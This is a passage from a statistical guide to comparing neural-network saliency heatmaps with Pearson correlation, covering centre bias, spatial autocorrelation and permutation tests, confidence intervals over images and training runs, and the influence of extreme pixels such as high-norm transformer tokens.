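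A heatmap of one person's gaze scores only 0.53, although that person saw the same photograph under the same conditions. In two seconds, a person's gaze rests on only about four to six points, so the heatmap is sparse and misses places where others looked. An r of about 0.5 can therefore come from a map that is accurate but incomplete.

The next two rows show correlations obtained without any information about the photograph. The central blob gets 0.38 because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle and people tend to look there. A gaze heatmap from a random other photograph gets 0.20 for much the same reason. If two networks' heatmaps both favour the centre, part of their correlation may be unrelated to how the networks process the particular image.

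This preference for the centre also affects more elaborate models. When Khatoonabadi and colleagues tested saliency models on compressed MPEG-4 video, a small central blob had a higher average r with human gaze than any of the models. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) found that the maps from four deep networks trained on human gaze depended mainly on distance from the centre, while two classical detectors responded to local differences in brightness. The maps from two such deep networks could therefore correlate well on almost any photograph.

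The central blob also helps put Wang and Vallejo's results in context. They call their average r of 0.515 between GPT-4o's maps and human gaze "moderate". For individual scenes, r ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. Gemini Pro averaged 0.57 and Claude 0.43. All three averages exceed the central blob's 0.38, but that figure comes from other photographs, with shorter viewing times and different blurring. Wang and Vallejo also told the models to favour the centre slightly. Without a central blob tested on the same 33 scenes, it is hard to know how much of the 0.515 reflects the content of the scenes.

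Bylinskii and colleagues also measured how r falls as a heatmap loses information. They set randomly chosen above-average pixels in the human gaze heatmap to zero. The correlation with the intact heatmap was 0.85 after they deleted 25% of these pixels, 0.70 after 50% and 0.50 after 75%. The deleted pixels were scattered, so part of every salient region remained. Deleting whole regions might give different values.

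### Missing regions and added regions

Bylinskii and colleagues note that r is symmetric, so it cannot show whether two maps differ because one lacks something or because the other has something extra.

Suppose a trusted network's heatmap highlights 20 cells out of 1,000, all equally. One candidate to replace it highlights only 10 of those cells, and another highlights all 20 plus 20 more. Both candidates' heatmaps have a correlation of 0.70 with the trusted network's. But they may call for different responses, because the first candidate may have stopped using half of the evidence, while the second may have picked up a new shortcut, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

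A simple remedy is to standardize both heatmaps, subtract the trusted network's from the candidate's, and plot the result. Large positive values show where the candidate's standardized saliency is much higher than the trusted network's, and large negative values show where it is much lower.

### An X-ray study with overlapping results

The reference points above are averages, which can conceal a wide spread, as in the X-ray study by Halimi Milani and colleagues. The test images showed a joint at the base of the skull that gradually fuses as the skeleton matures, and the task was to identify the stage of fusion. Suitable networks had been trained on images of this kind, while unsuitable ones had been trained on side-view X-rays of the head to choose a treatment for misaligned jaws.

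The reference network was a convolutional network with added attention layers, which identified the stage correctly about 80% of the time. Comparing heatmaps from the other networks with its average heatmap gave 586 values of r:

| | Suitable networks | Unsuitable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 274 | 312 |
| Mean r | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Lowest r | −0.77 | −0.79 |
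| Highest r | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The means differ clearly, but the ranges are almost the same. Some heatmaps from suitable networks had strongly negative correlations with the reference, and at least one from an unsuitable network reached 0.81. Because Grad-CAM had removed the negative scores, the negative correlations show that the heatmaps highlight different places rather than opposing evidence.

No cut-off for r would separate these groups well. If the values in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.5 would reject about 60% of the heatmaps from suitable networks and still accept about 10% of those from unsuitable ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.19, halfway between the means, would misclassify around 30% of each group.

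Halimi Milani and colleagues computed seven measures for each comparison: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, two measures of overlap, a structural similarity index and two distances between distributions. Instead of relying on a cut-off, they used these measures to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell suitable from unsuitable networks. It was 87.5% accurate on comparisons held out from training, whereas always answering "unsuitable" would have been 53% accurate.

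Pearson correlation was probably not the most useful of the seven measures, since the gap between the group means was about 1.1 standard deviations for r and about 1.5 for cosine similarity. The gap may be larger for cosine similarity because it does not centre the values, so it also responds to how broadly each heatmap is spread. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the researchers applied the same seven measures to the activations of an early layer instead of to heatmaps.

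Comparing each heatmap with an average also makes r harder to interpret, because it mixes differences between images with differences between networks. Suppose each of the reference network's heatmaps is the sum of a pattern common to all images and an image-specific part with three times the variance. Averaging over many images leaves only the common pattern. A single heatmap from the reference network would then have a correlation of √(1/4), or 0.5, with its own network's average. A second network whose heatmaps were identical to the reference network's would also get 0.5.

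The mean of 0.40 for suitable networks therefore does not measure how well they agreed with the reference network on individual images. Comparing both networks' heatmaps for the same image would remove this ambiguity. If only an average heatmap is available, correlating the reference network's own heatmaps with it would at least show what value to expect from a perfect match.

### Cut-offs and verbal labels

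Researchers disagree about which values of r to call "weak" or "strong". An r of 0.6 is moderate by the rule that Rusakov describes as widely accepted in biology, which calls values above 0.7 strong and values below 0.3 weak. *Concurrent and Convergent Validity of the Simple Lifestyle Indicator Questionnaire* lists that rule alongside one that counts 0.51 to 0.75 as strong. It also cites a review of published correlations in which anything above 0.3 was in the top third.

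Other medical studies differ just as much on what counts as a strong correlation. *Most European countries will miss EU targets on antibacterial use by 2030* calls a correlation strong only beyond 0.8. *Convergent validity of 12-item World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0)* calls rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.69 strong, but notes that no thresholds are commonly recommended.

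Papers on neural networks use labels for correlation strength just as loosely. *NeuroCanvas* (2026) compares how a model distributes its attention over the channels of a brain-wave recording under two ways of turning the recording into an image. It calls a correlation of 0.732 "strongly aligned" and one of 0.418 "relatively strong agreement", although the second was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

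According to Rusakov, the rule exists in biology because researchers usually want to predict one variable from another. People who compare heatmaps usually want to know whether two networks rely on the same evidence. How high r must be to show this depends on the attribution method, the resolution, the size of the highlighted areas and the images. An r of 0.6 may be high for noisy pixel gradients and low for smooth Grad-CAM heatmaps of centred objects.

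Reference values from the same set-up are a better guide to the size of r than a label such as "strong". The correlation between heatmaps from retrained copies of one network can serve as a practical ceiling, and the correlation between heatmaps for unrelated images can show how much arises without shared evidence. For example, with invented numbers, "r averaged 0.60, compared with 0.85 between retrained copies and 0.35 between heatmaps of different images" is far more informative than "the heatmaps were strongly correlated".

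## Testing a correlation against chance and averaging over images

Software that computes r often prints a p-value beside it. This is the probability of getting an r at least that far from zero if the two lists were unrelated. For heatmaps, it is usually far too small. The standard test converts r into

t = r √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

and compares t with the values that n independent pairs of numbers would produce by chance. But neighbouring cells of a heatmap are not independent, because a cell next to a high-scoring one usually scores high too. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation.

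Suppose Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid, and the software enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels. If the test counts all 50,176 pixels as independent, an r of 0.009 is significant at the 5% level. With the original 49 cells, r has to reach about 0.28. Enlarging the grid lowers the threshold by a factor of 32 without adding any information. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* makes the same point about brain maps, that the size of r is meaningful but its standard p-value depends on a rather arbitrary number of observations.

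The first remedy is to run the test on the grid that the attribution method computed. For Grad-CAM, that means saving the heatmap before enlarging it. For LIME, it means setting n to the number of patches. Plain gradients give a separate score for every pixel, so they have no coarser grid to use.

Even 49 overstates the number of independent observations if neighbouring cells on the small grid have similar scores. Viladomat, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Significance of Global and Local Correlations under Spatial Autocorrelation*, independently generated two smooth random maps of 10,201 cells each and got an r of 0.3 between them. The standard test gave a p-value of essentially zero. When they simulated many more independent pairs with the same smoothness, 16% had an r at least that far from zero.

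### Effective sample size

One correction replaces n with an effective sample size M, the number of independent cells that would make r vary by chance as much as it does for the smooth heatmaps. Clifford, Richardson and Hemon (1989), in *Assessing the Significance of the Correlation between Two Spatial Processes*, based their tests on this idea. With M independent cells, the variance of r under chance is 1/(M − 1), so

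M = 1 + 1/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of r for two unrelated heatmaps with the observed smoothness. Ignoring the subtraction of the means, this is approximately

σ² ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ a(dᵢⱼ) b(dᵢⱼ).

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between cells i and j, and a and b are the autocorrelations of the two heatmaps at that distance. If either heatmap has no autocorrelation, only the terms with i = j remain and M is about n. The standard test is therefore inaccurate only when both heatmaps are smooth.

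Suppose that in both 7 by 7 heatmaps the autocorrelation halves with every step across or down. The double sum is then 116, σ² is 116/2,401 = 0.048, and M is about 22. With M in place of n, r has to reach about 0.43 to pass the 5% test. *Modifying the t-test for assessing the correlation between 2 spatial processes* (Dutilleul, 1993) gives a formula that also accounts for subtracting the means. It raises M to between 24 and 25 and lowers the threshold to 0.40.

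The R function `modified.ttest`, from *SpatialPack* (Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas, 2016), estimates the autocorrelations and applies Dutilleul's formula. It took about five seconds for two 64 by 64 pixel images on a desktop computer of the time. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of pixels, so 224 by 224 images would take about 150 times as long.

This correction assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a Grad-CAM heatmap with one peak and many zeros. It can also produce too many false positives when the maps are very smooth. In the smoothest simulations by Viladomat and colleagues, correlations between unrelated maps were significant under Clifford's method about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

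### Surrogate heatmaps with the same smoothness

Another approach is to generate many random heatmaps that are as smooth as the real one and see how strongly they correlate with the other network's heatmap. Viladomat and colleagues measure smoothness with a variogram, which plots half the average squared difference between two cells against the distance between them. For pure noise, the variogram is flat. For a smooth heatmap, it starts low and rises, because nearby cells have similar scores. The test has five steps:

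1. Compute the variogram of network A's heatmap.
2. Shuffle the heatmap's cells at random, which removes any relation to network B's heatmap.
3. Smooth the shuffled heatmap by several different amounts. For each one, find the rescaling and added noise that bring its variogram closest to the original, and keep the best match.
4. Correlate the result with network B's heatmap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these correlations that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

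Viladomat and colleagues applied this test to maps of biodiversity and remoteness with more than 19,000 locations. The correlation was 0.224, and the p-value rose from effectively zero to 0.057. In their simulations, the test gave false positives between 5.0% and 7.5% of the time. A finer grid barely helped. For very smooth maps with a true correlation of 0.5, an ideal test detected the correlation 43% of the time with 441 cells and 42% of the time with 10,201.

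Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, adapted the method for neuroscience and released it as a Python package, BrainSMASH. It accepts any table of distances between cells, so it also works on a flat heatmap. The spin test, a popular alternative for brain maps, rotates one map around a sphere, so it can't be used on a flat grid. For brain structures without a spherical surface, *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* used Moran spectral randomization, which also generates surrogates with the original autocorrelation.

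Surrogates of this kind assume that the map is stationary, meaning that its variability and smoothness are the same everywhere. A heatmap with one peak on an empty background is not stationary. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, found that BrainSMASH and the spin test often missed real correlations between non-stationary maps. Heatmaps also carry a risk of false positives. Surrogates can have their peaks anywhere, so a tendency for both networks' heatmaps to peak near the centre can be enough to produce a low p-value.

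### Heatmaps from mismatched images

Pairing network A's heatmap for one image with network B's heatmap for another solves this problem, because mismatched pairs keep the smoothness, the peaks and any preference for the centre. They lose only the similarity that comes from both networks receiving the same image. In the gaze benchmark, a heatmap from another photograph still had an average r of 0.20.

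Weinstein, Vandekar and colleagues (2021), in *A simple permutation-based test of intermodal correspondence*, developed such a test for brain scans. They compared two kinds of scan from the same person with scans from different people. For heatmaps, the researcher first computes r for every image and averages the results. The next step is to shuffle network B's heatmaps among the images, compute the average again, and repeat this 999 times. Then

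p = (1 + number of shuffled averages at least as high as the real one) / 1,000.

Weinstein and colleagues compare absolute values, but keeping the signs is better here because the average correlation for mismatched heatmaps can be well above or below zero, and the question is whether matching raises it.

If the real average is 0.60 and the shuffled averages all lie between 0.33 and 0.37, the p-value is 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles can give, and matching the images adds about 0.25 to r. If the shuffled averages were around 0.58 instead, nearly all of the 0.60 would come from patterns that the networks repeat on every image.

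If the images come from several categories, shuffling them across all categories tests whether the networks agree on anything specific to the category or the image. Shuffling within each category tests only for agreement specific to the individual image.

The same idea works for a single image. Correlating network A's heatmap for that image with network B's heatmaps for 200 other images gives 200 chance values to compare with the real r.

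Wang and colleagues describe each brain map as an average pattern shared by everyone plus a part specific to the person. They show that Weinstein's test examines only the person-specific parts, while BrainSMASH, when applied to group averages, examines the shared patterns. A researcher can split heatmaps the same way by averaging each network's heatmaps over all images and subtracting that average from each heatmap. Correlating the two averages measures how similar the networks' heatmaps are in general, and correlating the remainders measures how similarly they depart from those averages on individual images.

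### A block bootstrap for one pair of heatmaps

The tests above check whether r is higher than expected by chance. A block bootstrap estimates how uncertain r is. An ordinary bootstrap repeatedly draws single cells at random with replacement and recomputes r, which treats the cells as independent. A block bootstrap draws whole blocks of neighbouring cells instead, which preserves the autocorrelation within each block.

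In *Where electrons conduct and where to change it*, Drabold and Ugwumadu (2026) used this method to compare maps of electrical properties in amorphous silicon. They divided the material into 64 cubic blocks and drew 400 resamples, always taking the same blocks from both maps. For two heatmaps of 28 by 28 cells, a researcher could divide each into 49 blocks of 4 by 4 cells, draw 49 blocks with replacement, and compute r from their cells. After 400 repetitions, the middle 95% of the r values form an approximate confidence interval.

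The blocks should be wider than the distance over which scores resemble each other, but there must be enough of them to resample. A 7 by 7 grid is too small to meet both conditions. The interval can also be very wide if most of the correlation comes from one peak, because each block is missing from about 36% of the resamples.

### Averaging over many images

Spatial autocorrelation is less of a problem when a study has many images. If each image contributes one value of r, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty of the average from how much r varies between images, without knowing how many independent cells each heatmap contains.

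Putting the pixels of all images into two long lists and computing a single r does not work. In this invented example, each image has three cells:

| | Network A | Network B | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Image 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 | −1 |
| Both images pooled | all six scores | all six scores | 0.95 |

The networks disagree completely within each image, but the pooled r is 0.95 because both give higher scores to image 2 overall. Pooling also gives the most weight to images whose scores vary most, and raw gradients can easily vary more in some images than in others.

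The number of images is therefore the sample size. Re Depaolini and Hasson computed heatmaps for 138 test images, so they have 138 observations, not 6.9 million, the number of pixels in those images at 224 by 224. Near-duplicates should count only once, so it makes sense to average r within each video first when frames come from the same video.

For DenseNet161, one of their six architectures, the Grad-CAM heatmaps from retrained variants had a mean r of 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across images. A 95% confidence interval for the mean takes three steps:

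1. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of images to get the standard error: 0.20/√138 = 0.017.
2. Multiply it by the critical value of t for 137 degrees of freedom: 1.98 × 0.017 = 0.034.
3. Subtract the result from the mean and add it: 0.78 ± 0.034, or about 0.75 to 0.81.

This interval describes the average over similar images, and individual images vary much more. Since r cannot exceed 1, a mean of 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.20 suggests that many images were close to 1 and some were far lower. A histogram would show this, and the median and quartiles would show part of it. An average can also be low even when a few images agree strongly. When Re Depaolini and Hasson compared architectures using pixel masking, the average correlations were mostly near zero, but some images had an r above 0.5.

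If the values are very skewed or there are few images, a bootstrap over images is a good alternative to the t interval. It draws whole images with replacement and recomputes the mean each time. Wang and colleagues resampled people 500 times in the same way to test the correlation between average brain maps. In their simulations with non-stationary maps, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5%, and the method detected real correlations more often than BrainSMASH did.

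### When to use Fisher's z

Some researchers transform each r before averaging, using Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

They average the z values and convert the result back to r. The transformation stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where estimates of r cluster close to the limit. It is useful when the values are noisy estimates of the same underlying correlation. Re Depaolini and Hasson used it this way when they randomly split their human raters into two groups 20 times and averaged the correlations between the groups' ratings. They did not describe using it for heatmaps.

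Heatmap correlations usually differ between images for real reasons, and averaging them through Fisher's z can then be misleading. Suppose three images have r values of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.20. Their ordinary mean is 0.56, but averaging through z gives 0.81, because the first image has a z of 2.65 and the others only 0.55 and 0.20. A single r of exactly 1 would make the average z infinite. For r values of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the choice of method hardly matters, since the ordinary mean is 0.60 and averaging through z gives 0.61.

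The ordinary mean is therefore the better default for describing a set of images. Fisher's z is still useful for confidence intervals when the correlations cluster near 1, because an interval computed on the z scale cannot extend past 1 when converted back to correlations. The write-up should state which average it reports.

### Images and training runs

A confidence interval based on images applies only to the networks that the researcher tested. To make a claim about two architectures or training procedures, the researcher also has to account for differences between training runs.

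Suppose a researcher trains five networks of each architecture, pairs them up, and compares each pair on the same 100 images. The five average correlations are 0.52, 0.61, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.63. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.053, so the standard error from training runs is 0.053/√5 = 0.024. If r, averaged over the five pairs, has a standard deviation of 0.20 across images, the standard error from images is 0.20/√100 = 0.020. Together they give roughly

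√(0.024² + 0.020²) = 0.031.

Using 10,000 images would reduce the second part to 0.002 but leave the total at about 0.024. Only more training runs would reduce the total much further. In the data-augmentation study by Dorneles and colleagues, for example, using only three random seeds probably limited precision far more than the number of images did.

Comparing every network with every other gives more pairs, but the pairs are not independent. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the ten variants of each architecture form 45 pairs, and each variant appears in nine of them. Dividing the standard deviation by √45 would therefore make the standard error too small. Resampling the ten networks, along with all the pairs they belong to, avoids this mistake.

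## How a few extreme pixels can decide the result

Pearson's r is the mean of the products zₓz_y of the two heatmaps' standardized scores, so a cell one standard deviation above the mean in both heatmaps adds 1/n to r. A cell ten standard deviations above the mean in both adds 100/n, as much as a hundred cells at one standard deviation. When a cell is equally far above the mean in both heatmaps, its contribution to r grows with the square of that distance, so a small group of very high scores can outweigh the rest of the image.

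The squares of the standardized scores average 1, so no cell can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. That limit is about 7 for a 7 by 7 grid and 224 for a 224 by 224 image. A heatmap with a single non-zero cell reaches this limit. For two such heatmaps, r depends only on whether their non-zero cells coincide. It is 1 if they do and almost exactly 0 if they don't.

### The influence function and the breakdown point

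Statisticians describe this sensitivity with an influence function, which gives the effect on an estimate of a tiny amount of data placed at a chosen point. Suppose both lists are standardized and a small share ε of the cells moves to the scores (x, y). Then r changes by about ε times

IF(x, y) = xy − r(x² + y²)/2.

Croux and Dehon (2010), in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*, credit this formula to a 1975 paper by Devlin, Gnanadesikan and Kettenring. In the derivation, the covariance moves from r to r + ε(xy − r), and the two variances move from 1 to 1 + ε(x² − 1) and 1 + ε(y² − 1). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances, and keeping only terms proportional to ε, gives the formula. The term xy is the cell's effect on the covariance. The other term comes from the denominator of r, because an extreme cell also increases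 the standard deviations.

With r = 0.4, a cell at (10, 10) has an influence of 100 − 40 = 60, and a cell at (10, −10) has an influence of −100 − 40 = −140. A cell at (10, 0) has an influence of −20, although it adds nothing to the covariance. At this value of r, a cell that is high in both heatmaps can also lower r. It raises r only if its standardized score in one heatmap is between about 0.21 and 4.8 times its score in the other.

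Doubling both x and y quadruples the influence, so the influence function is unbounded. Croux and Dehon summarize each coefficient by its largest possible influence, which is infinite for Pearson correlation and finite for Spearman correlation.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that can make it useless by taking arbitrary values. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, because half the values have to go wrong before it can move without limit. Since r always lies between −1 and 1, "useless" can mean close to −1 even though all the other cells agree well. A single cell can cause this if its score is high enough in one heatmap and low enough in the other. One cell is 1/n of the data, and this share approaches zero as n grows, so the breakdown point of r is zero.

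Scaling the heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 gives no protection, because it leaves r unchanged.

### Three formulas for a group of extreme cells

The influence function is accurate only for a tiny share of cells. For a larger group, it is possible to calculate r exactly. Call the cells outside the group the background. Measure each heatmap in units that give its background a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r₀ be the correlation between the two backgrounds. Now let m of the n cells have a height of k, in background standard deviations. Their weight relative to the background is

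q = mk²/n.

Suppose first that the m cells have height k in both heatmaps, and write p for their share m/n. The average product of the scores is (1 − p)r₀ + pk², and both means are pk. The covariance is therefore

(1 − p)r₀ + pk² − p²k² = (1 − p)(r₀ + q).

The same steps give (1 − p)(1 + q) for each variance. The factor 1 − p cancels, leaving r = (r₀ + q)/(1 + q).

If the extreme cells have height k in one heatmap and −k in the other, their products are negative and q changes sign in the numerator. If they have height k in one heatmap and equal the background mean in the other, they do not change the numerator and increase only the first heatmap's variance.

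As an illustration, take one patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, with a height of 14. The patch has 256 of the 50,176 cells, so q = 256 × 14²/50,176 = 1. Half a percent of the image then has as much weight as everything else. With a background correlation of 0.4, the results are:

| The patch is | Formula | r |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme in both heatmaps, with the same sign | (r₀ + q)/(1 + q) | 0.70 |
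| Extreme in both heatmaps, with opposite signs | (r₀ − q)/(1 + q) | −0.30 |
| Extreme in one heatmap, at the mean in the other | r₀/√(1 + q) | 0.28 |

The other 99.5% of the image is identical in all three rows. A researcher who saw only the coefficients might call the first pair similar, the second opposed and the third weakly related.

Because k enters as a square, the height of the patch matters more than its area:

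| Height k | q | Same sign | Opposite signs | One heatmap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 4.59 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.17 |

Enlarging a heatmap doesn't reduce a peak's effect on the correlation. If each cell of a 14 by 14 grid becomes 256 pixels, m and n both grow by a factor of 256 and q stays the same.

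The two networks may also have extreme patches in different places. Each patch then increases the variance of its own heatmap, and r falls to roughly r₀/(1 + q), which is 0.2 in the example.

Rearranging the first formula gives the background correlation, r₀ = r(1 + q) − q. With q = 1, an observed r of 0.5 means a background correlation of 0. Two heatmaps can therefore reach a correlation of 0.5 because of one shared patch, even if they are uncorrelated everywhere else.

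A single pixel has to be very extreme to have this much effect. If the rest of a 224 by 224 image has a correlation of 0.9, one pixel must be about 213 background standard deviations above the background mean in one heatmap and 213 below it in the other to bring r down to zero. This can happen when a heatmap is almost flat outside its peak, because the background standard deviation is then so small that even a modest score can be hundreds of standard deviations from the mean.

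Simulations agree with these formulas. Croux and Dehon drew samples of 200 pairs from a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.8, replaced some pairs with outliers at (5, −5), and recorded the mean squared error of r over 10,000 samples. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

| Share of outliers | q | r from the formula | Error from the formula | Error in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
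| 0% | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 1.25 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.50 | −0.49 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Two bad pairs out of 200 were enough to cut the coefficient almost in half, and ten reversed its sign.

Outliers can distort r even when they are scattered. Shevlyakov and Smirnov (2011), in *Robust Estimation of the Correlation Coefficient*, mixed pairs that had a correlation of 0.9 with pairs that had a correlation of −0.9 and ten times the spread. In samples of 1,000, r averaged −0.747. Calculating r for such a mixture gives about that value if the second group makes up about 10% of the pairs, and about zero if it makes up only 1%, so one pair in a hundred could hide a correlation of 0.9 in the rest.

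### Where extreme values in heatmaps come from

In plain gradient heatmaps, a few pixels often have much higher values than the rest. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that these pixels can ruin the colour scale of a plot, so it caps the scores at the 99th percentile before plotting. A researcher who looks at the capped picture but correlates the uncapped scores won't see which pixels dominate r.

Suppose that 0.1% of the pixels have a height of 30, so that q = 0.9, and that the backgrounds have a correlation of 0.1. Then r is 0.53 if both networks have their peaks at the same pixels, and 0.05 if the peaks fall on different pixels. Isolated peaks seem unlikely to fall on exactly the same pixels, so outliers in gradient heatmaps probably lower r more often than they raise it.

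A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. It usually has an extra class token that gathers information for the final answer, and the attention weights from this token to the patches are often used as a heatmap. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found sharp peaks in such heatmaps that did not correspond to objects. In a large version of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, the peaks came from about 2% of the tokens. The norms of these tokens, which measure the overall size of their numbers, were roughly ten times larger than usual.

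These tokens mostly belonged to patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. They had also lost much of the information about their own patch. A simple classifier identified a normal token's position in the image 42% of the time, but an outlier token's only 23% of the time. Outlier tokens held much more information about the whole image. Given one randomly chosen token per image, a classifier identified the type of aircraft with 79% accuracy from outlier tokens and 17% from normal ones. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little content to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with a few spare tokens, called registers, the outliers disappeared.

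A peak in an attention heatmap can land on a patch of empty sky that is irrelevant to the answer. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports the same pattern in the image encoders of models that process both images and text, where attention peaks coincide with high-norm tokens in repetitive background.

It is hard to predict which networks have this problem. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in small versions of two other transformers, DeiT3 and OpenCLIP. In one version of DINOv2, they found attention peaks that did not correspond to high-norm tokens, so checking the norms can miss some artefacts. In Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, the high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image instead of the background.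 The cause of the large norms is still unknown. If only one of the two transformers being compared has these outliers, the formula for a patch that is extreme in only one heatmap applies, and r understates how well the other patches agree.

Convolutional networks have a different problem at the image border. A filter centred on an edge cell extends beyond the grid, so most networks surround the grid with zeros (zero padding). *Mind the Pad* (2020) averaged the feature maps of the convolutional network ResNet-18 over 20 randomly generated inputs and found lines along the edges that grew stronger and more lopsided in deeper layers. Filling the border with mirrored or wrapped-around values instead of zeros reduced these lines. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared networks with and without zero padding and found that their accuracy differed more near the border than at the centre.

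Neither study measured saliency heatmaps, but Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of deep feature maps, so its heatmaps can contain such lines too. On a coarse grid, a line doesn't have to be very bright to affect r. One edge column of a 7 by 7 grid contains a seventh of the cells, so a height of about 2.6 is enough to give q = 1. If both networks use the same padding and have the same line, that line could raise r on every image.

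### When the peak is the message

A cell can be an outlier without being an error. A heatmap is meant to pick out the few places that matter most, so a good one may be nearly flat everywhere else. If two networks both give an enormous score to a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, that shared shortcut is the most important thing a comparison could find. The label should then dominate the coefficient, because a coefficient that ignored it would hide the problem.

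The usual argument for resisting outliers also assumes that they contaminate otherwise good data, which may not be true of a heatmap. Shevlyakov and Smirnov, for example, simulate a mixture of "good" and "bad" data and try to recover the correlation of the good data. The same computation produces every cell of a heatmap, so unless there is a reason to think the peak is an artefact, there is no separate, uncontaminated correlation for it to distort.

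Scattered peaks in gradient heatmaps can be hard to interpret. *SmoothGrad* considers the possibility that a few seemingly random pixels really are central to the network's decision. Alternatively, the gradient may fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, so a high value describes little more than the slope at that exact input. If averaging the heatmaps of slightly noisy copies of the image removes a peak, the second explanation is more likely.

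The clearest evidence comes from vision transformers, where researchers have moved the peaks. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outlier tokens in a version of OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By changing where those neurons were active, they could make the outliers appear at any patches they chose, even in the shape of a heart. Switching the neurons off reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, by about 20%. Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%.

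The network therefore depends on the outliers, but not on where in the image they appear. They are misleading in a heatmap that is supposed to show where the evidence is, so it is reasonable to treat them as errors when comparing two networks' evidence.

Researchers can run similar tests on other peaks. They can mask the extreme patch and see whether the output changes much, or shift the image by a few dozen pixels. A peak caused by an object should move with the object, while a peak caused by padding should stay at the border.

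Even if a peak is genuine, a single r doesn't show how well the heatmaps agree elsewhere. In the patch example, 0.70 combines perfect agreement about one patch with a correlation of 0.4 outside it. Reporting r with and without the patch gives readers both results, and no one has to decide which is the true correlation.

### Four checks for extreme cells

The first check is a scatter plot with one dot per cell, with network A's score on the horizontal axis and network B's on the vertical. If r describes the whole image, the dots form one elongated cloud. A round cloud with a few dots far to the upper right suggests that shared peaks produce the correlation. Dots far to the lower right or upper left are cells where the two scores have opposite signs, and dots far out along one axis are cells that are extreme in only one heatmap. With 50,176 pixels the dots overlap too much to read, so plotting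 the original coarse grid, or colouring each area of the plot by how many cells fall there, works better.

The next step is to calculate each cell's share of the covariance:

share of cell i = (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ).

The shares add up to 1. In the three-by-three worked example, the centre cell's share is 12/18, or 67%. In the patch example with matching signs, 0.5% of the cells account for about 71% of the covariance. Plotting the shares as a grid shows which cells contribute most to the correlation. When r is close to zero, the total in the denominator is tiny and the shares become huge, so it is easier to plot the value of zₓz_y/n for each cell. These values add up to r.

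Shares of the covariance don't show peaks that appear in only one heatmap. If the other heatmap is at its mean there, the product of the two deviations is zero, but the peak still lowers r by increasing its own heatmap's standard deviation. Each cell's share of its own heatmap's variance, (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ (xⱼ − x̄)², does show these peaks. In the patch example, the patch accounts for half of the variance.

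The third check is to recompute r without the most extreme 0.1% of cells and again without the most extreme 1%. One way to choose them is to rank the cells by the larger of their two absolute standardized scores. The same cells must be removed from both lists so that the remaining entries still line up. On a 224 by 224 image, the two cut-offs remove 50 and 502 pixels.

Using both cut-offs helps distinguish isolated pixels from larger patches. In the patch example, removing 50 pixels leaves most of the patch and lowers r only from 0.70 to 0.67. Removing 502 pixels takes out the whole patch, and r drops to about 0.4. On a 14 by 14 grid, 1% is only two cells, so it makes more sense to remove cells one at a time. Removing the centre cell in the worked example lowers r from 0.90 to 0.80, so those two heatmaps are also correlated outside the peak.

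Some decrease in the correlation is normal, because removing extreme values narrows the range of the data. For example, *Semantic projection* (2018) compared people's ratings of objects with ratings computed from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. To test whether outliers caused the correlations, the researchers removed the items with the most extreme human ratings one by one, up to 10 out of 50. The median correlation across 31 experiments fell from 0.62 to 0.50. But agreement among the human raters also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66, because people were less consistent about the items that remained.

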